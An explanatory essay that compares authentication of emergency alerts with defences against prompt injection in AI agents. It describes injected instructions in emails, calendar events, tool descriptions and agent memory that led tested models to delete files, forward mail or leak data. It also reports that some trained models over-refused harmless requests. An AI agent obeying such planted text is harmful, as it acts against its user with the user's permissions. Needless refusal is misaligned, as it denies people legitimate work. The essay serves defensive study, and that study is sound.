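In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. He considers it dangerous to assume, as many security professionals do, that the two have the same kind of solution. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can label the data, train the model to prioritize instructions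 or try to detect attacks, but all these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage it can do, for example with fixed rules outside the model that restrict its actions. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

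Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after programmers had built SQL into many websites without protecting them. It took a decade of break-ins to make safer methods standard. David C expects a similar wave of attacks if developers now add AI to most applications without planning for prompt injection.

The results for Opus 5, seven months later, weaken one step of this argument. No attacks succeeded in its browser tests, which led The Decoder to suggest that Anthropic might have solved the problem there. A model without a built-in boundary may still be able to learn one, since models learn many distinctions that nobody programmed into them, such as the difference between a question and a joke. If a model learned this boundary well enough, successful attacks could become very rare.

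But a low attack success rate doesn't guarantee safety. A parameterised query protects even against untested text because of how the database handles it, whereas a model's test score covers only the attacks that testers tried, and attackers will look for others. PromptArmor's result against Gemini 4 Carbon shows how a new test can find a weakness that others missed. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

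How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A one-in-fifty chance that the agent obeys a planted instruction is tolerable if that only moves a newsletter to the top of a summary, but not if it lets a stranger empty a bank account. Some designs try to provide the guarantee that the model lacks by restricting, from outside the model, what untrusted text can lead the agent to do.

### Showing a message and acting on it

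A forged phone alert appears on a screen, and a person decides what to do about it. Some prompt injections, such as the tulip sentence, likewise only change what the user reads. But when an agent has tools, an injected instruction can lead directly to an action, with the user's permissions and without the user seeing the instruction. David C therefore advises developers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

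The two attacks also differ in visibility. A false alert works only if people notice it, so the authorities are likely to hear about it quickly and can send a correction. An injected instruction often works best if nobody notices it, which is why Gray Swan's competition required attackers to hide what they had done. For example, a user may receive a good summary and never learn that the agent also forwarded an email.

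The formula for showing phone alerts gives a very different answer for agents. Let *p* now be the probability that the user would want the agent to follow an instruction it has found, *F* the harm from following a malicious one and *M* the harm from ignoring a legitimate one. The agent should follow the instruction only if *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). For the phone, a missed warning was 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold was 1% and the phone should often show a warning that is probably false. Now suppose an email tells the agent to send a confidential file to a new address. If leaking the file would be 99 times as bad as failing to send it, the threshold is 99%, so the agent should often refuse even when the instruction is probably genuine.

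## Digital signatures on warnings, and false alerts from genuine accounts

A phone could reject forged warnings if genuine ones carried a digital signature and the phone had the public key to check it. The American warning system already signs warnings for part of the route from officials to the public, but not for the last step from cell tower to phone.

### Where American warnings carry signatures

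Broadcasters, cable companies and satellite services pass on the federal gateway's warnings through the Emergency Alert System, which is separate from phone alerts. The FCC explains in its June 2026 order that a station's equipment can download a warning from the gateway over the internet or pick one up by listening to another station. Audible tones at the start of the broadcast encode the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time. Stations relay the tones from one to the next until the warning has covered the whole area. This older method is a useful backup because it works when the internet is down.

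How the recipient checks the sender depends on the link:

| Link | Check on the sender |
|---|---|
| Alerting authority to federal gateway | Digital signature |
| Federal gateway to broadcaster, over the internet | Digital signature |
| Other internet alert systems to broadcaster | Digital signature, if the message has one |
| Broadcaster to broadcaster, by audible tones | No signature |
| Federal gateway to mobile operator | Authentication between the two gateways |
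| Mast to phone | No signature |

The federal gateway holds the public keys of all the authorities that send warnings through it, and it signs every warning it issues. A station therefore needs only the gateway's public key to check a warning from any of the more than 2,000 authorities.

### Broadcasters refuse an invalid signature but accept a missing one

Since 2018, the FCC has required broadcasters to reject an internet-delivered warning if its signature is invalid, but its rules still let them broadcast a warning that has no signature. Someone who can get a false message to a station's equipment can therefore omit the signature instead of forging one.

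The FCC allowed unsigned warnings in 2018 because many state and local authorities did not yet sign theirs, and rejecting unsigned warnings could have blocked genuine ones. An expert council that advises the FCC recommended rejecting them anyway. Because many authorities now use the federal gateway, which requires signatures, the FCC has proposed that broadcasters reject any internet-delivered warning without a valid signature. It has asked for comments on how many state and local systems outside the gateway can sign warnings, and how long the others would need to start signing.

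In its June 2026 press release, the FCC (2026) lists authentication only as a change it is considering. The rules it adopted that day cover passwords, security updates and firewalls.

A stricter rule could lead stations to reject genuine warnings, for example because a station's key is out of date. The best available figure comes from a nationwide test in 2023, in which 23 of 20,682 participants (about one in 900) reported a signature problem. The true rate might be higher, because the figure relies on stations to report their own problems, and they knew that a test was coming.

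Suppose, as in the earlier example about phones, that one warning in 1,000 is a forgery and that every forgery fails the check. If one genuine warning in 900 also fails, then a warning that fails is about 53% likely to be genuine. A phone with a 1% threshold should show it. But a station that refuses a warning may do less harm than a phone that hides one, because the station may still receive the same warning as tones from another station, and many of its viewers have phones. If refusing a genuine warning did half as much harm as broadcasting a false one, the threshold would be 67%, so the station should refuse the warning.

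Signing the audible tones would be much harder. Tones carry data slowly, and the advisory council calculated that a signature made with a 2,048-bit key would add 8.6 seconds. Each station that relayed the warning would need to sign it again, so four stations in a row could add more than half a minute. A station would also need an up-to-date certificate for every other station and authority it might hear from. Certificates typically last a year, and stations renew them over the internet, which may be down in the disasters when the tones are needed as a backup. Even with signed tones, an attacker might be able to alter the spoken message that follows them. The FCC has asked for comments on these problems without proposing a rule.

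### Attackers who take over the station

In 2025, attackers took control of radio stations' equipment over the internet and broadcast alert tones with an offensive song. Similar attacks over more than a decade included a hoax zombie warning and a false "radiological hazard" alert to cable subscribers. These attacks, which led to the new password and firewall rules, did not depend on forged signatures.

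Many stations had made this easy. One group that commented on the FCC's plans found 730 servers that exposed the login page of a certain alerting device to the internet. Some stations had never changed their equipment's default password. In the 2023 test, about 23% of alerting devices ran outdated software or no longer received regular updates.

A signature on incoming warnings does not help if an attacker can put audio directly into a station's programme, because the false warning bypasses the check. The new rules are meant to keep attackers out of the equipment. Passwords must have at least 15 characters and contain no dictionary words, although stations may use other login methods that are at least as secure. Stations must also install security updates promptly and restrict remote access with a firewall or something similar. The rules take effect 60 days after their official publication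 and do not apply to mobile operators.

### Why signatures are harder to use on phones

The arrangement for broadcasters would not work unchanged for phones, even if the federal gateway signed each warning and every phone held the gateway's public key. A signature covers an exact message, and the operator broadcasts a short text in a format that phones can read instead of the file it received from the gateway, so the original signature would no longer match. Either the gateway would have to sign the final text, or the operator would have to sign it and phones would need the operators' keys as well.

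A phone taken to another country would also need that country's key, which it could not download on arrival without normal service. Manufacturers could install every country's keys in advance, but somebody would have to collect them, confirm that each came from the right authority and keep the list up to date.

If a country's private key leaks, phones must be told to stop trusting it, which is called revoking the key. A phone that has been switched off for months, or has no data connection, would miss the message and keep accepting forgeries. Keys that expire quickly limit this danger, but phones must then collect new keys more often, and a phone that misses an update may reject a genuine warning.

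Phones that manufacturers no longer update would go on displaying every warning, signed or not, so for some years signatures would protect only people with newer phones. Those newer phones would still need a rule for unsigned warnings. Rejecting unsigned warnings would hide genuine ones in countries that had not started signing, but accepting them would leave the same gap that American broadcasters have now.

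A signature also takes up space. One made with a 2,048-bit key is 256 bytes long, while some NIST-approved methods produce signatures of 64 bytes. This is manageable for an ordinary warning of a few hundred characters, but even a short signature would make the few-byte first notice of an earthquake many times longer. The phone could show the notice at once and check a signature that arrived later, but people would then react before the check had finished. The FCC also asks, in connection with broadcasting, whether signatures should withstand future quantum computers, which generally takes more space.

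A valid signature also doesn't show that a warning is new. An attacker could record a genuine flood warning and broadcast it again a month later with its original signature. For a phone to reject the replayed warning, the signed text would need to include the time and the area, and the phone would need to know the current time and its approximate location.

Finally, phones could safely hide warnings that fail the check only if they very rarely rejected genuine ones. In the earlier example, they would have to reject fewer than about one genuine warning in 100,000. The broadcasters' rate of one in 900 is more than 100 times higher, even though they are professional organisations that use a single federal key. A phone that cannot meet this standard could still use signatures to label doubtful warnings.

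### What 3GPP studied and did not adopt

3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile standards, has considered these problems for more than a decade. Its draft study (3GPP, 2012) covered how to choose a signature method, how to replace one that became unsafe, and which part of the network should protect the delivery of keys. It treated the short first notice and the longer message that follows as a separate topic. It also considered networks shared by several operators, where it may be less obvious whose key a phone should use.

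The work continued under a new number, and 3GPP's *Specification #: 33.969* lists the result as a technical report. A 3GPP technical report can record a study of possible solutions, while manufacturers build equipment to a technical specification. ETSI published an edition of the report in July 2022, still titled as a study. 3GPP had also planned a specification for the security architecture of public warnings, which could have turned the research into requirements, but now lists it as withdrawn.

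Meanwhile, 3GPP was studying fake base stations on 5G more generally. In 3GPP's *Short-lived public key-based solution for KI#2* (2021), five organisations, including the operator Deutsche Telekom and the US National Security Agency, asked it to add a scheme based on short-lived public keys to that study. Their proposal drew on the cell broadcast standard and the earlier study of warnings. This shows that serious engineering organisations thought signatures were worth pursuing, but inclusion in the study would only make their scheme a candidate. According to the FCC, 3GPP last published an update to the 5G study in 2023, with several candidate solutions. Phone makers and operators still had no common method to implement.

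### Why the FCC did not require protection for phones

In 2022, the FCC proposed that mobile operators take steps to ensure that phones display only valid alerts. In June 2026, it dropped the proposal and declined to require further protection against fake base stations.

The FCC gave several reasons. No successful attack of this kind on American phone alerts had been reported, although a 2016 report by the agency's advisers had warned that fake base stations could send false alerts and that attackers could block or change real ones. Nobody who commented on the 2022 proposal supported a rule on fake base stations. AT&T and the wireless industry's trade association preferred to leave the matter to international standards bodies, and a telecoms standards organisation questioned whether an attack could realistically succeed.

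Others wanted phone alerts to be more secure. Washington State's emergency managers asked for authentication from the sender to the public, with safeguards to ensure that people receive exactly what the authority sent. The FCC replied that no one who favoured stronger measures had adequately explained how the benefits would outweigh the costs. Because operators take part voluntarily, an expensive requirement could also lead some to leave.

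The lack of reported attacks is some evidence that the danger is small. Criminals who own fake base stations can make money from fraudulent text messages, whereas a false tornado warning earns them nothing unless it leads people to a fraudulent website. But a small attack might go unreported. Phones do not report the warnings they display, so an operator might not notice the attack, and people who saw the alert might mistake it for an official error. In the laboratory, every phone that the three research groups tested displayed forged alerts, so it is hard to argue that an attack could not work. A single rare attack, such as one on a crowded stadium, could also do most of the harm, so the lack of past attacks is a poor guide to that risk.

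The FCC encouraged the standards body 3GPP to turn its candidate solutions into recommendations that operators could implement. The FCC is therefore waiting for 3GPP to finish a method, while 3GPP leaves it to regulators to decide whether one is necessary. Unless one of them acts first, phones will probably keep displaying unsigned warnings.

### Hawaii: a genuine account and a false belief

Even if phones checked signatures perfectly, people would still receive false warnings from real alerting authorities. Hawaii's false missile warning of January 2018 came from the state's own emergency management agency.

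The FCC's investigation found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change by playing a recorded message to the staff. The recording repeated the word "exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert said afterwards that he had heard only that sentence and believed that a missile was on its way. He selected the live alert from a menu and clicked to confirm it when prompted, and nobody else had to approve it.

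The officer was authorized to send warnings and used the agency's real account, and the message reached phones unaltered. Even if every link had used signatures, the warning would have passed all the checks. A "verified sender" label might even have made the alarm worse, because people would have had one less reason to doubt the warning. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

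The confirmation prompt did not help because it went to the same person who had made the mistake. A colleague who understood that it was a drill could have stopped him, and the agency later required two people to send such alerts.

### Brazil: genuine accounts in the wrong hands

At 23:41 on Friday 19 June 2026, someone used Brazil's national warning platform to send a false alert to Rio de Janeiro. Another went to Curitiba four minutes later, and more followed between 1:20 and 1:23 the next morning. They were "extreme alerts", the highest level in the system. Some contained only strange words such as "misantropia" (misanthropy), and others announced an alien attack.

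Millions of people received the alerts, according to Correio Braziliense's *Susto na madrugada* (2026). The national civil defence agency counted ten improper messages, nine by cell broadcast and one by SMS. The agency took the platform offline at 1:30, according to the *Nota oficial* (2026) from Paraná's state justice department (Secretaria de Estado da Justiça e Cidadania). That was almost two hours after the first alerts and seven minutes after the last.

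*Credenciais do Pará emitiram alerta falso* (Correio Braziliense, 2026) quotes the initial findings that the national civil defence secretariat sent to the Federal Police. The alerts appeared to have come through the accounts of two civil defence officials in the northern state of Pará. One account sent the messages to Rio and Curitiba, and the other sent the rest. *Contas de agentes do PA dispararam falso alerta da Defesa Civil* (Vargas, 2026) also traces the alerts to Pará officials' accounts. The Paraná justice department said someone outside the civil defence system had ordered the alerts remotely.

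These alerts would have looked to recipients much like ones from a fake base station, but a fake base station can reach only nearby phones. In Brazil, the official platform passed the false alerts to real mobile networks, which delivered them to cities as far apart as Curitiba and Rio Branco (more than 2,000 kilometres). An attacker with a stolen account can therefore reach far more people than one with a transmitter in a car. However, the platform recorded which account had sent each alert, and officials could stop the attack by switching the platform off, whereas they have no such switch for someone else's transmitter.

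If the platform had signed every alert it sent, the false ones would have carried valid signatures too, because it would have signed for anyone who logged in, including an attacker with a stolen password. Signatures could have helped only if the official's private key was somewhere the attacker could not reach. For example, if each official had to plug in a small device that holds the key, a stolen password would not be enough to sign an alert.

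Authorisation also failed. The secretariat found signs that at least one account could operate without the proper territorial restriction, and had sent or tried to send alerts to places its users should not have had permission to warn. An official in Pará has no obvious reason to warn people in Rio de Janeiro. A working territorial limit would have stopped those alerts even after the attacker had logged in, but it would not have prevented false alerts within Pará.

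It is less clear how the attacker obtained the credentials. Matheus Puppe, a researcher in digital law, told Correio Braziliense that it was basically social engineering, meaning that someone tricked a person into giving access. In its repair plan, the ministry responsible for the platform instead referred to credentials leaked on hidden parts of the internet. The Federal Police were still investigating on 26 June, when Correio Braziliense's *Nova blindagem contra piratas* (2026) described the plan.

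By then, the ministry had already restricted access to its internal network and required officials to log in through the government's central identity service. It was also preparing to let the states return, with their officials using new passwords, a private network connection and a second proof of identity. A new version of the platform, due by the end of July, would give users less freedom in wording alerts. This would limit what an attacker could do with a stolen account, but it may also make unusual emergencies harder for officials to describe.

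Requiring a second approver might have prevented the Hawaii alert, but it would be less certain to help here. The attacker reportedly had the credentials of two officials in the same state, and might have used one account to approve alerts from the other. The approver would need to be someone whose account the attacker was unlikely to have, such as an official at the national centre.

For a time, Brazil had a strict version of that arrangement. When the platform returned to service on 21 June, only the national centre for disaster risk could use it. A state that wanted to warn residents of a landslide had to ask the centre to send the alert. This kept stolen state accounts from sending anything, but also added a step to every genuine warning.

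## Signatures and instruction ranks for agents

If Brazil's false alerts had been signed, the signatures would have been valid, because the attacker used real officials' accounts. Agents have this problem too, but the model first needs some way to tell who wrote each part of its input. The weakest methods put marks around outside text and rely on the model to notice them. The strongest use cryptographic signatures, which ordinary software checks before the agent can act.

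### Marks around outside text

Researchers at Microsoft developed methods called spotlighting. The developer's software alters any outside text before the model reads it, and the developer's instructions describe the alteration and tell the model not to obey text altered that way. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) compared three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The simplest puts special symbols at the beginning and end of a document. Another puts a symbol between all the words, so the whole document is marked. The third rewrites the document in a standard code, which the model has to decode as it reads.

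The tests used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. With no defence, about 60% of the attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made little difference. Putting symbols at both ends of the document cut the success rate by about half, putting them between the words cut it to about 3%, and encoding the text cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, although the stronger GPT-4 still performed well.

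The keyword attack is easy to score, but it is a weak test because it isn't designed to overcome the marks. Hines and colleagues warn that an attacker who learned which symbols the developer used could easily defeat the simplest version of marking.

Google tried spotlighting on emails by inserting marks at regular intervals in the sender's name, the subject and the body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly by breaking up the wording of the injected instruction. If so, the marks may be less useful for showing the model where text came from than their designers hoped, and they may not protect against every kind of text.

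Training the model usually works better than adding warnings to its input. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results nearly as good as training from adding a few special tokens to the input, whose numerical values are optimised for security. A developer can leave them out when security matters less. But whether the agent obeys outside text still depends on the model alone, with no check by other software.

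### Teaching a model to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models were open to attack because they gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a hierarchy that puts the developer first, then the user, then text from tools.

The model also had to learn to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit with the higher ones. To teach this, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks. The model learned to answer as it would have answered the whole request. When instructions conflicted, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. The training examples for web browsing came from a second model, which learned to write injections that confused the first model.

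Training improved the model's resistance on all the main tests, by up to 63%. The model also became better at resisting injections from tools other than the browser, even though the training had not covered them. However, it refused more harmless requests in two tests designed to provoke this mistake. Describing the ranking in the developer's instructions worked much less well than training.

The method is now standard. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points to provider documents such as GPT-5's system card, which sets out a chain of command that developers typically enforce through dedicated training. OpenAI now uses four ranks: system (its own rules), developer, user and tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*₁ to *C*₄ be the responses that would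 satisfy the instructions at each rank, from system down to tool. At each rank, the model narrows the set if it can:

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if at least one response is in both sets

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ otherwise

For example, if the developer says never to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model ignores the user's request. If the user instead asks for a reply in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions.

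This rule only settles conflicts, and many injected instructions do not conflict with anything. In the tulip example, the user had not said which email should come first, and a summary can start with the tulips and still cover all three emails. An agent applying the rule literally would therefore put the tulips first. The rule also would not stop the agent from forwarding an email to a stranger unless someone of higher rank had forbidden it. A ranking therefore needs a further rule that instructions in tool outputs carry no authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes such a rule as a default, and Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing.

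Experiments on agents with memory suggest that explicit prohibitions matter. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested agents that managed files and kept notes in a memory that an attacker could write to. In one test, all ten models deleted files after reading a casual request in memory that gave a reason but claimed no authority. Such failures largely disappeared when the developer's instructions explicitly prohibited deletion, which gave the models a conflict to resolve between those instructions and the request.

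Leong also used the internal activity of four models to identify what kind of source a piece of text came from, with at least 97.5% accuracy. When the formatting marks were removed, accuracy fell to chance. The models therefore seem to register the labels on a text, but this does not show that they use the labels to decide whether to obey it.

### How much more training helps

Guo and colleagues further trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on conflicts between instructions of different ranks. An attacking model wrote a conflicting message, tried it on the latest version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it using the result. A short program, rather than another model, graded each answer.

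Average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents, which used a fixed set of attacks, it rose from 44% to 100%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that many published defences could be defeated by attacks adapted to them. Testing with people who revise their attacks is therefore a better guide to an agent's resistance than a perfect score on a fixed set.

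Guo and colleagues also ran a test of that kind, with 127 paid testers. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the newly trained one, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the new model and 33 against the original. When a second copy of the model checked the answers, the success rate fell to 7.1%. The tasks involved things like keeping a password secret, so the results do not measure how often an agent would obey a malicious email.

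The extra training made judges slightly less likely to prefer the model's answers to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, with the rate falling from 71% to 66%. The training also had to include harmless requests that looked forbidden, because without them the model made unnecessary refusals much more often.

More ranks might help an agent distinguish, say, a company's own records from an unknown website. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five ranks and reports that earlier published methods stopped at three or four. But a model with more ranks still has to apply them correctly each time it reads an attack.

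### Secret words and tags in the prompt

Some researchers have tried to move part of the check out of the model by giving the user's instructions a mark that an attacker cannot copy. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) uses a secret code word. When the user asks to delete a file, a program replaces "delete" with a word that does not occur in ordinary language. The model translates the secret word into a real deletion command, but translates an ordinary "delete" into an invalid one. A separate program carries out only the real command.

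None of the unsigned attack commands in Suo's tests succeeded against either of the two models. But one model, a small one that Suo had trained for the purpose, sometimes failed to carry out the user's signed commands, and succeeded only 73% of the time in the multilingual test. The experiment covered only one command, deletion. Unlike a cryptographic signature, the code word is the same each time, so anyone who learns it can use it in a new command.

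The method in *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this risk by generating new secret tags for every request. It puts one tag around the user's instruction and another around the outside text. The model may answer every instruction it finds, but it must put its answer to the user inside a third tag and any other answers inside a fourth. Ordinary software then keeps only what is inside the third tag.

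With GPT-3.5, FATH cut the success rate of every type of attack to nearly zero, including attacks by someone who knew how the defence worked but not the secret tags. With the small Llama 3 model, the success rate was at most 10% for ordinary attacks but 26% to 34% for attacks adapted to the defence. Answer quality also fell, from 8.3 to 6.7 out of 10 with Llama 3 and from 7.9 to 6.9 with GPT-3.5. Developers had to write detailed instructions for each application.

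The software in FATH can check a tag perfectly, but the model determines which answer goes inside it. If an injected instruction gets the model to put the attacker's answer in the user's tag, the software will accept it. When the researchers removed parts of the defence in tests on GPT-3.5, adapted attacks succeeded 6% to 18% of the time without the secret tags and 34% to 56% of the time without the instructions for sorting the answers. Most of the protection therefore came from the model's ability to follow the sorting instructions.

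*Robustness via Referencing* (2025) similarly divides the work between the model and software. The model has to cite the tag of the instruction that each of its answers responds to, and the software removes answers to anything except the user's instruction. This again depends on the model citing the right tag.

### Signing instructions and checking them outside the model

Later designs add checks before the model reads the text or after it proposes an action. *A2AS* (2025) attaches a code to each prompt, calculated from its origin, content and other details, so that software can reject altered prompts. In its example, a user asks an email assistant to review all their emails for a weekly report. The code can show that the user's request is unaltered, but the assistant must then read emails from other people, which may still be unsafe.

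*Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes a related method, called Encrypted Prompt, that attaches the user's current permissions to the request. Software checks those permissions before it carries out any action the model proposes.

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) extends signatures to the instructions an agent writes for itself. If a user asks for an analysis of quarterly sales, the agent might break this into steps such as searching a report for revenue figures. Each step carries a signature, a link to the previous step and a copy of the original request. A step can only keep or narrow the previous step's permissions, so a request without access to passwords cannot lead to a step that has it.

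However, the agent signs these steps with its own key, so if an injected instruction leads it to write a harmful step within its permissions, the signature will still be valid. Rajagopalan and Rao therefore suggest using a model to judge whether each step still serves the original request, which brings back the uncertainty they wanted to avoid. They report that their system detected every attack in a test covering six categories, with no false alarms. Rajagopalan's company, MACAW Security, develops the platform they built it on.

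In Leong's experiments, software outside the model rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned, and prevented every deletion outside the folders that a signed token allowed. Leong describes this as a test that fixed rules worked correctly, not as an estimate of how they would fare against an attacker who adapted to them. But when someone with a valid token asked the agent to delete files within the permitted folders, it did so in 31 of 42 trials. The software could check whether the token allowed deletion, but not whether anyone should delete those particular files.

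### Signed tools and agent identities

An agent may use tools from many makers, often connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model reads each tool's description to decide when and how to use it, so a malicious description can mislead the model before the agent opens any email. The maker might also change a harmless tool after the user has approved it.

*Tool Metadata Poisoning*, by gkanellopoulos, points out that, according to the MCP specification, developers should treat tool descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the protocol cannot enforce this. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that the tool's maker sign the whole description, including the permissions the tool needs. The software that connects the agent to the tool would then check the signature, without relying on the model. Any change to how the tool works would require a new signature and fresh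 approval. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes how a registry could support this by storing makers' public keys, signed descriptions and a history of changes.

These signatures would stop an impostor from replacing a bank's payment tool with a copy that has a misleading description, but they would not show that the bank's tool is safe in every situation. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) gives the example of a properly signed file-deletion tool that an attacker can still get an agent to misuse.

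A signed description also does not cover the text that the tool returns later. In a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes an attack in which researchers put malicious instructions in a Google Calendar event. The user's calendar tool can be genuine and work as described, and still return a stranger's words. The same post discusses labels that tool makers can add, such as "read-only". Software can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but a dishonest maker can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway. In practice, most software treats any installed tool as trusted.

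Agents also work with each other through A2A, a protocol in which each agent publishes a card with its address, its abilities and how to log in. Another agent reads the card before the two have established any trust. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, explains that someone who altered the card could redirect requests to another machine or remove the login requirement. A signature can prevent this, but AG2 makes both signing cards and checking signatures optional.

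According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, cards may carry signatures under the A2A specification, and software should check any that are present. American broadcasters have a similar rule for warnings. Both rules leave a gap, because an impostor can leave the signature off. A developer can close the gap by refusing unsigned cards, but must also decide whose signatures to accept and what to do when a key is no longer safe. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation describes software that fetches the public key from the location named with the signature. An impostor could name the location of its own key, so the software also needs a list of accepted signers.

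Other proposals would sign more of the traffic. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes giving agents cryptographic "passports" and signing every message between an agent and its tools, with protection against replays. It is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), a model's tool requests run only after software has checked them against a policy, signed them, verified the signature and logged the result.

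*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) tests what identity checks add to ordinary access rules. Of 2,000 synthetic requests, 101 had forged or misused credentials. The access rules stopped 93 of these, and checking signatures stopped the other eight. But 96 of 206 prompt-injected requests (46.6%) got through with or without the signature check. These requests came from agents with valid identities and asked for tools that the agents were allowed to use. No live model took part, so 46.6% is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The test does show that an attacker who can influence a genuine agent does not need to forge its identity.

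### What a signed email proves

Email already has a widely used signature system, DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). When a dental surgery sends an email, its mail server uses a private key to sign the text and some of the headers. The surgery publishes the matching public key in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. The recipient's mail server looks up the key and checks the signature before any AI model reads the email.

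If the signature is valid, a server with the private key for the surgery's domain signed the email, and nobody has changed the signed parts since. This exposes simple impostors, but a valid signature can accompany several kinds of email that the agent should not obey:

| What happened | DKIM result | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without the key claims to write from the surgery's domain | No valid signature for that domain | Whether a genuine email failed the check by accident |
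| An attacker registers a similar domain and signs from there | Valid for the attacker's domain | Whether the user has any reason to trust the domain |
| An attacker logs in to the receptionist's email account | Valid for the surgery | Whether the receptionist wrote it |
| The surgery's website emails out a comment that a stranger left on it | Valid for the surgery | Who wrote the comment |
| The receptionist asks the agent to send the user's entire medical history | Valid for the surgery | Whether the user wants the agent to send it |

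An attacker who owns a domain can sign email with DKIM just as a dental surgery can, and the signature will correctly identify the attacker's domain. The stranger's comment is a different problem because the email really does come from the surgery. DKIM signs the message as a whole and does not record who wrote each sentence. A signed web page with comments, shared document or calendar would have the same limitation.

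Even if a request really comes from the receptionist, it may be one the agent shouldn't follow. The user asked the agent to put an appointment in the calendar, and the surgery is a good source for the time, but it has no right to direct what else the agent does with the user's files.

Genuine messages can also fail DKIM checks. A mailing list may add a footer to an email before passing it on, which can invalidate the original signature. An agent that ignored all unsigned or altered emails would miss some legitimate ones.

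### Few people may give orders, but anyone can publish

How much a valid signature tells an agent depends on how easily an attacker could get one. The odds that an instruction is legitimate change as follows:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of legitimate messages that pass ÷ share of malicious messages that pass)

Suppose a user would want an agent to follow half of the instructions it finds in emails. Attackers can sign emails from their own domains, so suppose 90% of the malicious emails have a valid DKIM signature, compared with 99% of the legitimate ones. A valid signature is then only 1.1 times as likely on a legitimate email as on a malicious one, so it raises the probability that the instruction is legitimate from 50% to about 52%.

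Now suppose the software accepts only a few keys that the user has approved. If 99% of legitimate messages pass but only one malicious message in 1,000 does, the odds that a passing message is legitimate rise to 990 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. That is above the 99% threshold for sending a confidential file in the earlier example. These figures are invented. The cryptography can be equally good in both cases, but the second check limits who can pass.

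Signatures are therefore most useful for the developer, the user and approved tool makers, the few parties who may give an agent orders or supply its tools. In a simple chat application, the software already knows which text came from the developer and which from the user, so a signature may add little. A signature is more useful when an instruction passes through several agents or sits in a memory that others can write to, because the software can use it to check whether the instruction came from the user.

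On the open web, the number of possible authors is far greater, and most have no right to command the agent. Even if every page carried a signature from its real author, an agent comparing hotel prices should not obey a hotel's instruction to book a room. Much of the web also consists of harmless instructions meant for people, such as "call this number" or "complete the form below". Hines and colleagues point out that a model can follow these by accident, without any attacker. A signature would identify who wrote these instructions, but the agent would still need to treat them as information rather than commands.

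### When the user says "do what this ticket says"

Users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document. A programmer might tell a coding agent to "do what this ticket says", where the ticket describes a fault and how to fix it. The ticket, like a project's README file, is a tool output to which the user has given some authority. Wallace and colleagues listed their model's blanket rule against following instructions found while browsing as something to refine in later work.

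A detail in a tool output can determine what an agent should do. Ali and colleagues tested a rule that let an agent send messages and invitations only to people whom the user had named or who were in the organisation's directory. The rule wrongly blocked five tasks in which the user wanted to invite someone to a Slack workspace and the person's address was on a web page.

A signature can make delegation safer by letting software check that a particular engineer wrote the ticket and that nobody has changed it since the programmer approved it. *HDP* (2026) adds a signed record of what a person has delegated and of each agent that passes the task on. The delegated authority is harder for an attacker to reuse because it expires after 24 hours by default and is valid only in the session for which it was issued.

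An engineer may paste a customer's complaint into a ticket and sign the whole ticket. The signature then covers the customer's words, even though the engineer may have meant them only as evidence of the fault. The HDP proposal acknowledges a similar limit. If an injected instruction leads a genuine agent to sign a misleading account of its own action, the signatures will not reveal it.

The programmer also has to say how much authority the ticket has. A ticket about a broken login page could reasonably include instructions to edit the page and run some tests. If it also includes an instruction to send the customer database to an outside address, the agent should not assume that the programmer agreed to that. The programmer could be clearer by asking the agent to follow the ticket but change only the login page's files. Software could enforce that limit without working out which sentences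 in the ticket are orders.

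## Checking a message against independent sources

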